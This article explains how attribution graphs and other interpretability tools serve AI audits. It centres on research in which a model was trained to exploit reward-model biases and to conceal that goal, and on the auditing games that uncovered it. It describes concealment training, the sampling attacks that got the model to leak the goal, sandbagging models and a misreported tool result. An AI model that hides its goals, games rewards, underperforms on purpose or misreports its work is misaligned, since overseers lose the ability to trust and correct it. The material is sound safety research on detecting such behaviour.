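# Attribution graphs in model audits and safety investigations

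## What an attribution graph shows and what an audit asks

An attribution graph maps the internal steps a language model took to produce one output. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, the concepts active inside the model and the candidate outputs. Each edge has a number for how much one node contributed directly to another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the current form of the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library for building graphs on models whose weights anyone can download.

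In AI safety, an audit is an investigation of whether a model has hidden goals, deceptive habits or other faults. Many audits use behavioural methods, which study a model only through its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. Some also look inside the model for signs that a concept such as deception was active. Tracing a model's computation with an attribution graph usually takes more effort than either approach, so the case for using it in an audit depends on whether it can show something they cannot.

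### Features and transcoders

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces one new token at a time. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update. Attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with many artificial neurons. The model then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

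Investigators learn little from reading neurons one by one, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units inside a model that tend to be active when a recognisable concept is present. To label a feature, someone reads the texts on which it is most active and names what they have in common. The label can be wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expected the problem to be worse among "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

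The best-known way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. This gives a list of the concepts present at a given token and the strength of each. The list doesn't show how the model got from one concept to the next, because the MLPs between early-layer and later-layer features are made up of neurons that nobody can interpret.

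A transcoder closes that gap by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a state. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic uses, a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs, since one feature can replace a chain of near-copies that amplify each other from layer to layer. In one graph about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the shortened path may differ from the route the original model takes.

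### Building the graph

A replacement model substitutes transcoder features for all of the original model's MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The replacement only roughly approximates the original. On a smaller 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a test set that excluded easy cases.

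For a single prompt, investigators can make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. They run the original model, record the error in the transcoder's output at each layer and position, and add that error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors, which keep activations in range, at their recorded values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this local replacement model reproduces the original's output only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it. The method guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

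Holding those parts fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, and a linear effect reduces to a multiplication. For a source node *s* and a target node *t*, the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effective weight from source to target. To find the weight, the software takes the direction in which the source feature writes, carries it along every route that passes through no other feature, including routes through the fixed attention patterns, and measures how well the result lines up with the direction to which the target responds. The edges coming into a feature add up to its activation before a threshold sets small values to zero. A graph is thus a kind of bookkeeping, in which every active feature has an itemised list of what made it active. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same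 formula, with a separate transcoder for each layer, to a Google model that takes images as well as text.

An attribution graph has four types of node: prompt tokens, active features, output logits and error nodes. An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one place. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so investigators prune it. The software first calculates each node's total influence on the output. It ignores the signs of the edges, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, multiplies the weights along every path from a node to the output, and adds up the results. By default, it then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For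 one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a looser threshold left 236.

The next step takes a good deal of human judgement. Several features often play the same role on a given prompt, and the investigator merges them into one group, called a supernode. On the prompt that asked for the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different ways, but only the word's first letter mattered for the task. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered the cases they needed.

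An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the investigator strengthens or suppresses a feature in that model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues tested a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a more direct path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

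Confirming that one feature directly affects the next proves little when attention is held fixed, because the effect follows from the same arithmetic that produced the edge between them. Effects two or more steps away are more informative, and changes in what the model writes are the most informative. Investigators often have to push a feature well below zero to change the output at all. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to their interventions capturing only part of each mechanism.

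### An invented example

Suppose an assistant model guesses that a train leaves at 9:15. Later in the conversation, the user asks when the train leaves. The model checks a timetable tool, which returns 9:40, but still tells the user 9:15. An investigator builds a graph for the output "9:15", treated here as a single token. All the numbers below are invented.

| Node | Activation | Effective weight | Contribution to "9:15" | Share, ignoring signs |
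|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" feature | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| "Stored answer" feature | 2.0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 60.0% |
| "Timetable result" feature | 3.0 | −0.30 | −0.90 | 18.0% |
| Prompt tokens | – | – | 0.34 | 6.8% |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.60 | 12.0% |

The contributions add up to a score of 3.20. The deception feature is four times as active as the stored answer but contributes about a nineteenth as much to the score.

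The deception feature could still matter indirectly, by feeding the stored answer, so the investigator looks one step further back. The stored answer has an activation of 2.0. Features on the earlier guess supply 1.9 of that, and the deception feature supplies 0.1 (8.0 times a weight of 0.0125), or 5%. Since the stored answer has a 60% share, this adds 3 percentage points and brings the deception feature's total influence to 6.2%.

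From these figures, the investigator predicts that switching off the deception feature should lower the score from 3.20 to 2.89, with 0.16 lost directly and 0.15 lost through the stored answer. Switching off the stored answer should lower the score to 0.20. If the rival output "9:40" has a score of 1.50 and stays there, only switching off the stored answer should change what the user reads. The investigator now tries both interventions in the original model.

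Feature search means looking up which features are active on a text without tracing their causes or effects. Someone who had used only feature search here would have found deception at the top of the list and might have reported that the model lied. Feature search can establish that a concept was present, but showing that the concept drove the output also requires the weights. Here, the weights point to a stale answer that the model failed to update. The deception feature may have been active simply because the conversation contained two conflicting times.

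On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. For pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier one, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

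An investigator could also expose the misleading deception feature without tracing, by finding it through feature search, suppressing it, and seeing that the answer stays the same. The graph also helps identify the alternative explanation, the stored answer, among hundreds of active features, most of which nobody would think to test. A purely behavioural experiment would help too, such as deleting the earlier guess from the conversation and checking whether the model now reports 9:40. That result would support the stale answer explanation, but it would also support the theory that the model was covering up its mistake, since there would no longer be a mistake to cover up.

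### The other instruments

Behavioural testing means giving a model many prompts, varying them, and reading the responses. It requires few resources, measures the behaviour users will encounter, and needs no access to the model's internals. But different internal causes can produce the same text, and a model trained to conceal something may also conceal it from the tester.

Feature search, usually with a sparse autoencoder, can detect concepts that are never stated in the model's output. The search depends on the autoencoder having learned a feature for the concept and on someone having labelled that feature correctly.

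An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked an oracle direct questions, such as what secret word the model under study had learned to hint at but never state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The paper warns, however, that oracles often guess wrong without expressing doubt, and that they expose no mechanism. A correct answer can also mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activation and answered from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this confound makes oracles hard to evaluate.

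A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that turns an activation into text with one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the investigator doesn't need to think of a question first. The texts contain many false details, and the team reads them for recurring themes. Good reconstruction does not show that the text is reliable. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a pair initially trained on implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal pair, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

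### Four jobs in an audit

Auditors ask different things of their tools, and evidence that suffices for one job can be nearly worthless for another.

To find unknown problems, an auditor needs a tool that can run over many conversations, with little work on each, and produce leads that nobody had listed in advance. The leads need not be causal, or even very reliable, as long as someone can check them afterwards. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to this job because an investigator must first pick the prompt and the output token to explain. Within that prompt, a graph can still reveal a step that no one was looking for.

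Explaining a known problem takes causal evidence. The investigator needs a path from something in the input to the output, and an intervention in the original model showing that the path affects the output. If the claim is about a recurring behavior rather than a single odd reply, the same path must also appear on other prompts that produce the behavior. Researchers designed tracing for this kind of explanation.

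Deciding between rival explanations is harder because evidence that fits both doesn't help. The auditor needs a test for which the explanations predict different results. In the Dallas case, the model might have memorised the sentence's ending, or it might have worked out the state first. Swapping Texas for California made the model answer "Sacramento", which could happen only if the model was using the intermediate step. The graph also contained the shortcut, so neither explanation was complete. Anthropic faced a similar choice, between deception and a precomputed answer, when it investigated a tool result that Claude Opus 4.6 had misreported.

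To point to a repair, an audit must link the behavior to something a developer can change, such as the training data, the reward or the instructions. Attribution graphs don't make this link, because their nodes don't include training examples. The clearest example comes from a different tool, natural language autoencoders. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the autoencoder texts suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. This finding supports the diagnosis, but fully proving the repair would require training a model on corrected data and showing that it no longer switches language.

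### Limits to keep in mind

Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. In the train example, the graph for "9:15" does not explain why the model did not then mention the discrepancy. Explaining that would require a graph for another token, and the deception feature might well matter in that graph. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

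A second difficulty is that the transcoder fails to capture part of the computation. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that comes from prompt tokens through features, with the rest starting at error nodes. On 100 prompts, the best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617, which leaves nearly two fifths of the influence unexplained. The unexplained part can include what an auditor wants to examine. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so if a model misbehaves because a feature that usually makes it cautious was suppressed, the graph will not show that feature unless the investigator adds it.

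It is easy to forget that an attribution graph holds attention fixed. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model had recognised the right date, because attention had selected the option. The same limit applies to the train example. If the deception feature worked by drawing attention away from the timetable's 9:40, its edges would still be tiny. The usual intervention would also miss this, since Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed there too. The investigator would have to let the model recompute its attention before ruling deception out.

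## A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

An auditing tool is hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain what hidden goals the model has, if any. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a goal. They trained a version of Claude Haiku to pursue the goal and keep it secret, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams found the goal, and attribution graphs played no reported part in their success.

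The planted goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to write answers that score highly. These scores are an imperfect stand-in for human preferences, so if a reward model gives flattery high scores, the language model learns to flatter. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that pursued high scores for their own sake, doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when the user clearly wouldn't like it.

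### How Anthropic made the model

The training had three stages. A group that included Marks later repeated them on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta makes public. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions. A "model organism" is a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it.

In the first stage, Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid. They also give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The documents were plain text rather than conversations, as in a model's initial training, so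 at this point the model had learned about the biases but had not practiced exploiting them. The researchers put a tag in front of each document to keep the model from revealing the goal when someone sampled text from it with an empty prompt.

The second stage taught the model to act on what it had read. Marks and colleagues first trained it to imitate replies that a model had written under special instructions, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others. In the Llama version, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed the model writing the replies to maximise its reward-model score, to plan in private how to exploit the relevant biases, and to claim, if asked, that its goal was to be helpful, honest and harmless. They then deleted the instructions and the plans and trained on what remained. The training data therefore contained requests for recipes followed by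 recipes with chocolate, without any explanation of why the chocolate was included.

Both versions held five biases out of this stage. For the Llama model, the group discarded every training example in which one of the five appeared or could have appeared.

The third stage trained the model to conceal its goal. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flaws in training might have shaped a model's behaviour. Hiding the goal of getting high scores is therefore part of pursuing it. In the Llama version, a Claude model acted as the interrogator, sometimes writing the opening words of the target's reply to push it towards a confession. The group then trained the target to prefer replies that revealed nothing. Before this stage, when the interrogator asked about its habit of restating percentages as odds, the target attributed the habit to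 biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards, it replied that odds were just a helpful way to express probabilities. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already had information about the hidden goal.

### A general goal or a list of habits

The five held-out biases let the researchers check whether the model had learned more than the specific behaviors it was trained on, such as putting chocolate in soup. One held-out bias was a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model wrote more of these verses as its training on other biases went on, even though it was never rewarded for them.

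The model had still read about the five held-out biases in the invented documents. A stricter test used biases it had never encountered. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points. The user then asked about a different article. Control prompts attributed the preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician instead. A model that goes along with any preference it reads about would respond equally to all of these prompts. In the Haiku model, the gap between the reward-model prompts and the controls grew by 11 percentage points over training, which is fairly good evidence that it gave reward models special status. The gap hardly grew in the Llama model.

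The replication also shows how easily planting the objective could have failed. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate high-scoring replies, it exploited the trained biases more often and the held-out ones less often than before. When they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, it exploited both more often. They suspect that their filter let through some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, and that imitation taught the model not to exploit those biases. If they had tested only the trained biases, they could easily have mistaken a model that had learned a set of habits for one with a goal.

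### Four teams and what they found

The teams knew neither the goal nor how Anthropic had trained the model. Three of them had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth had only API access, so it could only send the model prompts and read the replies. The audit lasted a few days, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours. All three teams with weights and data found the goal, and the API-only team did not.

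The winning teams used feature search, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. With a sparse autoencoder, auditors could see features related to the hidden goal activate even when the user asked something harmless. This is a strong lead because nothing in the conversation would prompt anyone to ask about reward models.

One behavioural attack worked because Anthropic had trained the model to conceal its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user. An auditor could end the prompt where the user's next message would begin and let the model write that message. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans".

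Training-data search starts from an oddity in the model's replies. An auditor who has noticed chocolate in a soup recipe can look for training documents that mention both chocolate and recipes. Here, such a search could turn up a document that predicts the chocolate, attributes it to reward models, and describes other biases to check. The developer would also know which training data to remove, which a feature or a confession wouldn't reveal. Finding the document doesn't prove that it influences the model's behavior, so the auditor still has to test the model for the other biases.

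The audit can't separate the effect of having the model's weights from the effect of having its training data, because the three winning teams had both and the fourth had neither. It therefore doesn't show that internal access made the difference, though it is often summarised that way. Three wins out of four also can't be treated as a success rate, because auditors differ in skill and a team that has learned the answer can't play again, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out. That paper gave the same game to AI agents, which can play it many times, and found that both interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning.

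### Testing techniques with the answer known

After the audit, Marks and colleagues studied eight techniques with investigators who knew the model's goal. This kind of study can measure how often a technique produces evidence, but not whether an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have recognised it.

The techniques included two ways of making the model write as someone other than the assistant. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed information about reward-model biases. When it continued a third-person text about an assistant that was behaving strangely, 11.4% did. Even these low rates can be useful because an auditor can easily generate many samples. If samples are independent, 100 user messages give about a 70% chance of at least one revealing sample, and 20 third-person texts give about 91%. The auditor must then notice the revealing passage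 among dozens of uninformative ones and judge it credible.

These attacks work only if the concealment training leaves a gap. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the Llama version, which had been through a different form of concealment training. The group took 100 samples with each attack. For the user-message attack, the drop is weak evidence of a difference, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce no leaks in about 30% of such runs. For the third-person attack, the drop from 11.4% to almost nothing is far too large to be chance. A developer who trained a model to hide its goal, or a training process that happened to reward hiding it, could block these attacks without changing the goal.

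For feature search, Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, which made it more likely to learn a feature for reward-model biases. Sheshadri and colleagues used an off-the-shelf autoencoder for Llama that had not been trained on those documents. They ranked features by their activity on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Among the top 20, they found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the invented documents.

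An auditor might not have recognised that this feature was important. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, along with some text about AI, so its usual label would not have suggested a hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues saw its importance because they already had the list of biases, and they say they don't know whether it would have helped a blind team. A developer auditing its own model can train an autoencoder on the model's training data, as Anthropic did, but an outside auditor usually can't.

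### Whether a planted goal is easier to find

Researchers planted this goal with a narrow, purpose-made set of texts, and a goal that arose in ordinary training might leave fainter traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides good evidence for this concern. It examined 33 models with various planted facts and behaviours, comparing each one's activations with those of the model from which it was made. The average difference over just the first five tokens of random web text pointed to the subject of the extra training. For example, a model with false beliefs about baking shifted towards culinary words on pages that had nothing to do with food. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed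 most of the effect.

The 33 models did not include the one from the audit, but Kocher and colleagues studied models closer to it. Their method compares the scores that a model and its predecessor give to possible next words, again on unrelated text, and collects the words whose scores have risen most. On models with injected biases, one pass of the method turned up words related to about a third of the biases, before anyone had asked the models a question. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found hidden behaviours easier to uncover when models had learned them from written descriptions than when they had learned them from examples; Marks and colleagues used both kinds of training.

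Sheshadri and colleagues defend the design on the grounds that the threat is realistic. Language models do exploit the biases of reward models, and they cite sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a known result. They add that the model has taken on a general goal, as a misaligned system might, and that it withstands ordinary questioning. Planting the goal also gives auditors a known answer to check their findings against, which a naturally arising goal cannot provide. However, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that implanted behaviours may not represent those of real models.

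This defence is convincing about the type of goal but less informative about how easy the goal was to find. All three successful approaches benefited from written descriptions of the goal in the training data. The training-data search could find those documents, the autoencoder could learn a feature from them, and the model could state the goal because it had been trained on a description of it. If a model drifted towards flattery because flattery scored well, there might be no such documents, and the model might be unable to describe what it was doing. The audit shows that skilled people with good access can find a goal of the kind planted here, but it is much weaker evidence that they could find one that nobody had described.

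Planted faults aren't always easy to find, however. In a later auditing game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors could not reliably identify the models that deliberately underperformed. In another, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor identified every saboteur, but nobody had trained those models to hide. How hard a fault is to find depends on the kind of fault and how well it is concealed, as well as on whether someone planted it.

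### The baseline for tracing

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs of the model that exploits reward models in a separate project, when they already knew its goal. Their graphs therefore aren't evidence that tracing would have discovered the goal, and it was possible to discover it without tracing. The audit included no blind comparison in which some teams had attribution graphs and others had only feature search, with the same time and data.

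Other methods had already identified the goal. Tests with held-out and new biases had also shown that it was general, and feature search had shown that the model represented it during innocent conversations. A graph that only confirmed either finding would add little for the extra work.

The audit left open how the goal produced any particular reply. When the model recommends chocolate for a soup, it may be pursuing a high score from a reward model or repeating a habit learned in training. Testing the model on held-out biases can't distinguish between these explanations, because chocolate was one of the trained biases and both predict the same recipe. As in the train example, suppressing the suspect features would show whether they mattered, but not what else led the model to recommend chocolate. Tracing is better suited to finding those other causes than any of the tools that succeeded in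 the audit.

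## Tracing the planted objective inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues traced the soup recommendation and two other replies in which the same model exploited a supposed reward-model bias. The model recommended "chocolate" mostly out of habit, but features for reward-model biases played a much larger part in the other two replies.

### Fitting a transcoder to the altered model

The extra training had changed the model, so the team trained a new cross-layer transcoder on it. The new transcoder had 10 million features, a third as many as the one for the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team trained it on the kind of text used in a model's initial training and on the invented documents about the Oxford study. They left out all text formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, including the later training examples in which the model exploited biases.

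The transcoder could therefore learn a feature for reward-model biases from the documents, but it had no examples to teach it a feature for "the assistant is now exploiting a bias". If the feature learned from documents is active in a conversation, that suggests the model is reusing a concept it learned from the documents. However, the transcoder was not trained on conversations, so its labels, which come from documents, may fit them less well. Before relying on those labels, an investigator would want to know how accurately the transcoder reproduced the model's activations on conversations.

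One feature was easy to label because, on document text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the Oxford study or the biases described in it. Five others were harder to interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues identified them by combining three clues. The five features raised the scores of words connected with particular biases, such as those involving voting, safe drinking water, emergency calls and the populations of countries. Some of the texts that activated these features most strongly mentioned the biases. The features also received strong input from the first feature in the attribution graphs. Anyone using the first two clues needs to know what the biases are.

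### Active in every conversation

The team then presented each of 100 short questions and statements twice, once as a human's message to an assistant and once as plain text.

| Feature | Active in conversations | Active in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model biases (the clearly labelled feature) | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
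| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

The one plain text that activated the main feature asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. The wording was the same in both versions, so the conversation format must switch the features on. The five related features add less evidence than they seem to. The team chose them partly for their strong input from the main feature, and a feature that gets much of its input from something always active will often be active too.

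Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the biases whenever it writes as the assistant. They think this link "most likely" formed during the later training, when the model learned to act on the biases, though it might have formed earlier. The invented documents were about AI models and how companies train them, so a feature learned from them might respond to the labels "Human" and "Assistant" even in a model that had never been trained to exploit anything. However, the feature was inactive on nearly all other document text, some of which was presumably about AI. Running the same 100 prompts on the model after it was trained on the documents, but before any further training, would test this directly. If the later training created the link, the feature should rarely be active in that earlier model.

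### What it means to tie a goal to the assistant

A language model can continue any text, and developers train it to write one side of a conversation as a particular character, the assistant. Lindsey and colleagues say that the planted objective has become part of that character. In the graphs, this appears as positive edges from features for "Human", "Assistant" and AI into the reward-model features. Every conversation contains those labels, so the reward-model features switch on before the model processes the topic.

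The reward-model features don't produce the same behaviour every time, because features for the topic also have to contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the features for adding a closing remark switch on when their input exceeds 5, and that the reward-model features and poetry features each supply 3. When a user asks the assistant for a poem, the total is 6 and the model adds a remark. A question about geography activates only the reward-model features, and a poem in an ordinary book activates only the poetry features, so in both cases the total is 3 and the model doesn't add a remark.

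The 100-prompt test compares conversations with plain text, so it can't show whether the features are specific to the assistant or common to conversations in general. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because in the work by Marks and colleagues the model sometimes revealed information about the biases while writing the user's messages. Measuring the features separately on the user's and the assistant's words could settle this.

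### The poem that comments on itself

When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote one and then added a second verse about the task, beginning "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". It did something similar in about 85% of samples. Self-referential verses were among the held-out biases.

Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the word "And", which begins the extra verse. The reward-model features were active and received their input mainly from the features for the conversation format. The reward-model features and poetry features together activated several groups of features for adding to a text that already seems complete. Two of these groups raised the score of "And".

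The team then held the reward-model features at minus ten times their normal activation. The probability of a self-referential verse at the end of this poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. The probability of "Human", which marks the start of the user's turn, rose from 23% to 73%, making it the most likely next token. The model therefore usually stopped after the poem, as an ordinary assistant would.

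This is good evidence that the features affect the behaviour. It doesn't show how much of the behaviour they normally account for, because multiplying them by minus ten goes far beyond switching them off. If the effect is proportional, the features' contribution changes by eleven times its usual size. Setting them to zero would give a better estimate of how much the model ordinarily depends on them.

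### Law schools and emergency calls

In the second example, a user asked for top law schools. The model listed five, praised their faculties and job placement rates, and then reminded the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime. Recommending emergency calls in legal contexts was another held-out bias. When the team sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list, 42% mentioned calling 911, and another 56% urged the user to vote. Encouraging people to vote was a trained bias, although the training concerned political discussions.

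The graph explains the first word after the list, where the model changes the subject. Reward-model features and law features together activated features for phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", as well as features for reporting things to the authorities and for civic engagement. Since either reminder could begin with "Remember", the graph shows why the model started on a reminder but shows little about how it chose between the two. Explaining that choice would require a graph for a later word.

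Holding the reward-model features at minus ten times their normal activation reduced mentions of 911 from 42% to 6% and mentions of voting from 56% to zero. Across the 50 samples, biased endings fell from 49 to three. The effect was narrower than in the poem. Lindsey and colleagues found that "Human" was again the most likely next token, but only at 22%, with "It" at 21%. The model would often still have added something other than these two reminders.

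This example is the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Only one of the two behaviours was trained, but both nearly disappeared when the team suppressed the same features.

### Chocolate in the soup

The user asked the model to name, in one word, the best ingredient to put in a soup, and it answered "Chocolate". Training had directly rewarded this behaviour, unlike the extra verse and the emergency call.

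In the graph, reward-model features contributed to "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but both contributions were weak. Stronger contributions came from features unrelated to reward models, such as those for herbs and aromatics. These features are active in recipes without chocolate, yet here they directly raised the score of "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues infer that training gave the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate whenever food preparation comes up, in addition to strengthening the general mechanism.

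Even so, suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer to "Vegetables". An investigator who had found these features by feature search and tried only this intervention might well have concluded that the planted objective caused the model to answer "Chocolate". The graph suggests otherwise, and the two results are compatible because a strong enough intervention can change the answer even when the features normally have little influence on it. Before any intervention, Lindsey and colleagues measured "Chocolate" at 49% and "Vegetables" at 11%, a gap of about 1.5 between the model's scores for the two answers. The weaker of the two interventions they plotted for this prompt held features at minus three times their normal activation. If the effect is proportional, this changes each feature's contribution by four times its normal size, so a group of features that normally adds less than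 0.4 to the score for "Chocolate" could close the gap.

The distinction would matter to a developer trying to repair the model. Training that removed the link between the assistant and reward-model biases could leave the chocolate habit in place, and the developer might wrongly believe that the repair had failed. Wrongly believing that it had worked would be more worrying. This could happen if training stopped the model from recommending chocolate but left the general mechanism intact, so that the model still added reminders about 911.

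### A goal or a set of habits

None of this settles whether the model has a goal. The graphs add to the evidence from the held-out biases by showing that the same features contribute to several unrelated behaviours, including untrained ones. We would not expect this if the model had only learned separate habits, each from its own rewards.

However, a more sophisticated version of the habit theory does fit the graphs. The model might have learned many associations, such as one between legal topics and emergency calls, just by reading about them together in the documents. Later training could then have strengthened all of these at once by linking the concept they share, reward-model biases, to the conversation format. On this account, conversations keep the associations active and the topic determines which one appears in the reply, without the model trying to score well.

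Two details support this reading. The related features directly make words for particular biases more likely, as one would expect of stored associations. The main feature is active in every conversation, so its activity doesn't indicate whether exploiting a bias would be useful in a particular one.

Another case from the same paper is an example of stronger evidence that a model is pursuing an outcome. Lindsey and colleagues gave the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The model had represented the end of the line before writing it, and changing that representation changed the words leading up to it. By contrast, the three graphs of the altered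 model, as the team describes them, contain no feature for the score a reply would receive and no step that compares possible replies by their scores. Such steps could still exist in the parts of the model that the transcoder failed to capture.

The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens when the model learns of a new preference. Stored associations from the documents can't explain a response to a bias that the documents never mentioned. Marks and colleagues found such a response with their news articles, which gives the goal reading some support that the graphs don't. An investigator could build a graph for a reply in which the model adopts bullet points after reading that reward models like them. If the same reward-model features contribute to the bullet points, and suppressing them removes the bullet points, those features do more than recall the documents. If other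 features produce the bullet points instead, the model responds to new preferences through a separate mechanism, and the features in the three examples may do little more than recall the documents.

Whether the evidence points to a goal therefore depends on what "goal" means. If it means a general disposition to do what the model has read that reward models like, the behavioural tests support it and the graphs show part of how it works. The graphs don't settle whether the model has a goal in the sense of choosing actions because of the score they are expected to earn. The soup example is another reason for caution, because a model with a goal in either sense can still act from habit in a particular reply.

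### Explanation and discovery

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the model's goal when they carried out the case study "Uncovering Hidden Goals in a Misaligned Model", and this knowledge shaped nearly every step. They included the invented documents in the transcoder's training text and recognised the related features partly from the list of biases. They also chose prompts that would set off known biases, and built the graphs at the words where the biased behaviour began. A blind auditor would have had to make these choices without knowing the goal or the biases.

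Tracing could conceivably lead a blind auditor to the goal. A reminder to call 911 at the end of a list of law schools is strange enough for anyone to notice. Tracing back from "Remember", the auditor would reach the reward-model features, and the texts that activate the main one would point to the Oxford study. But this works only if the transcoder has learned that feature, which probably requires training it on the documents. An auditor who has the documents would likely find the study sooner by searching them, as in the blind audit that *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports.

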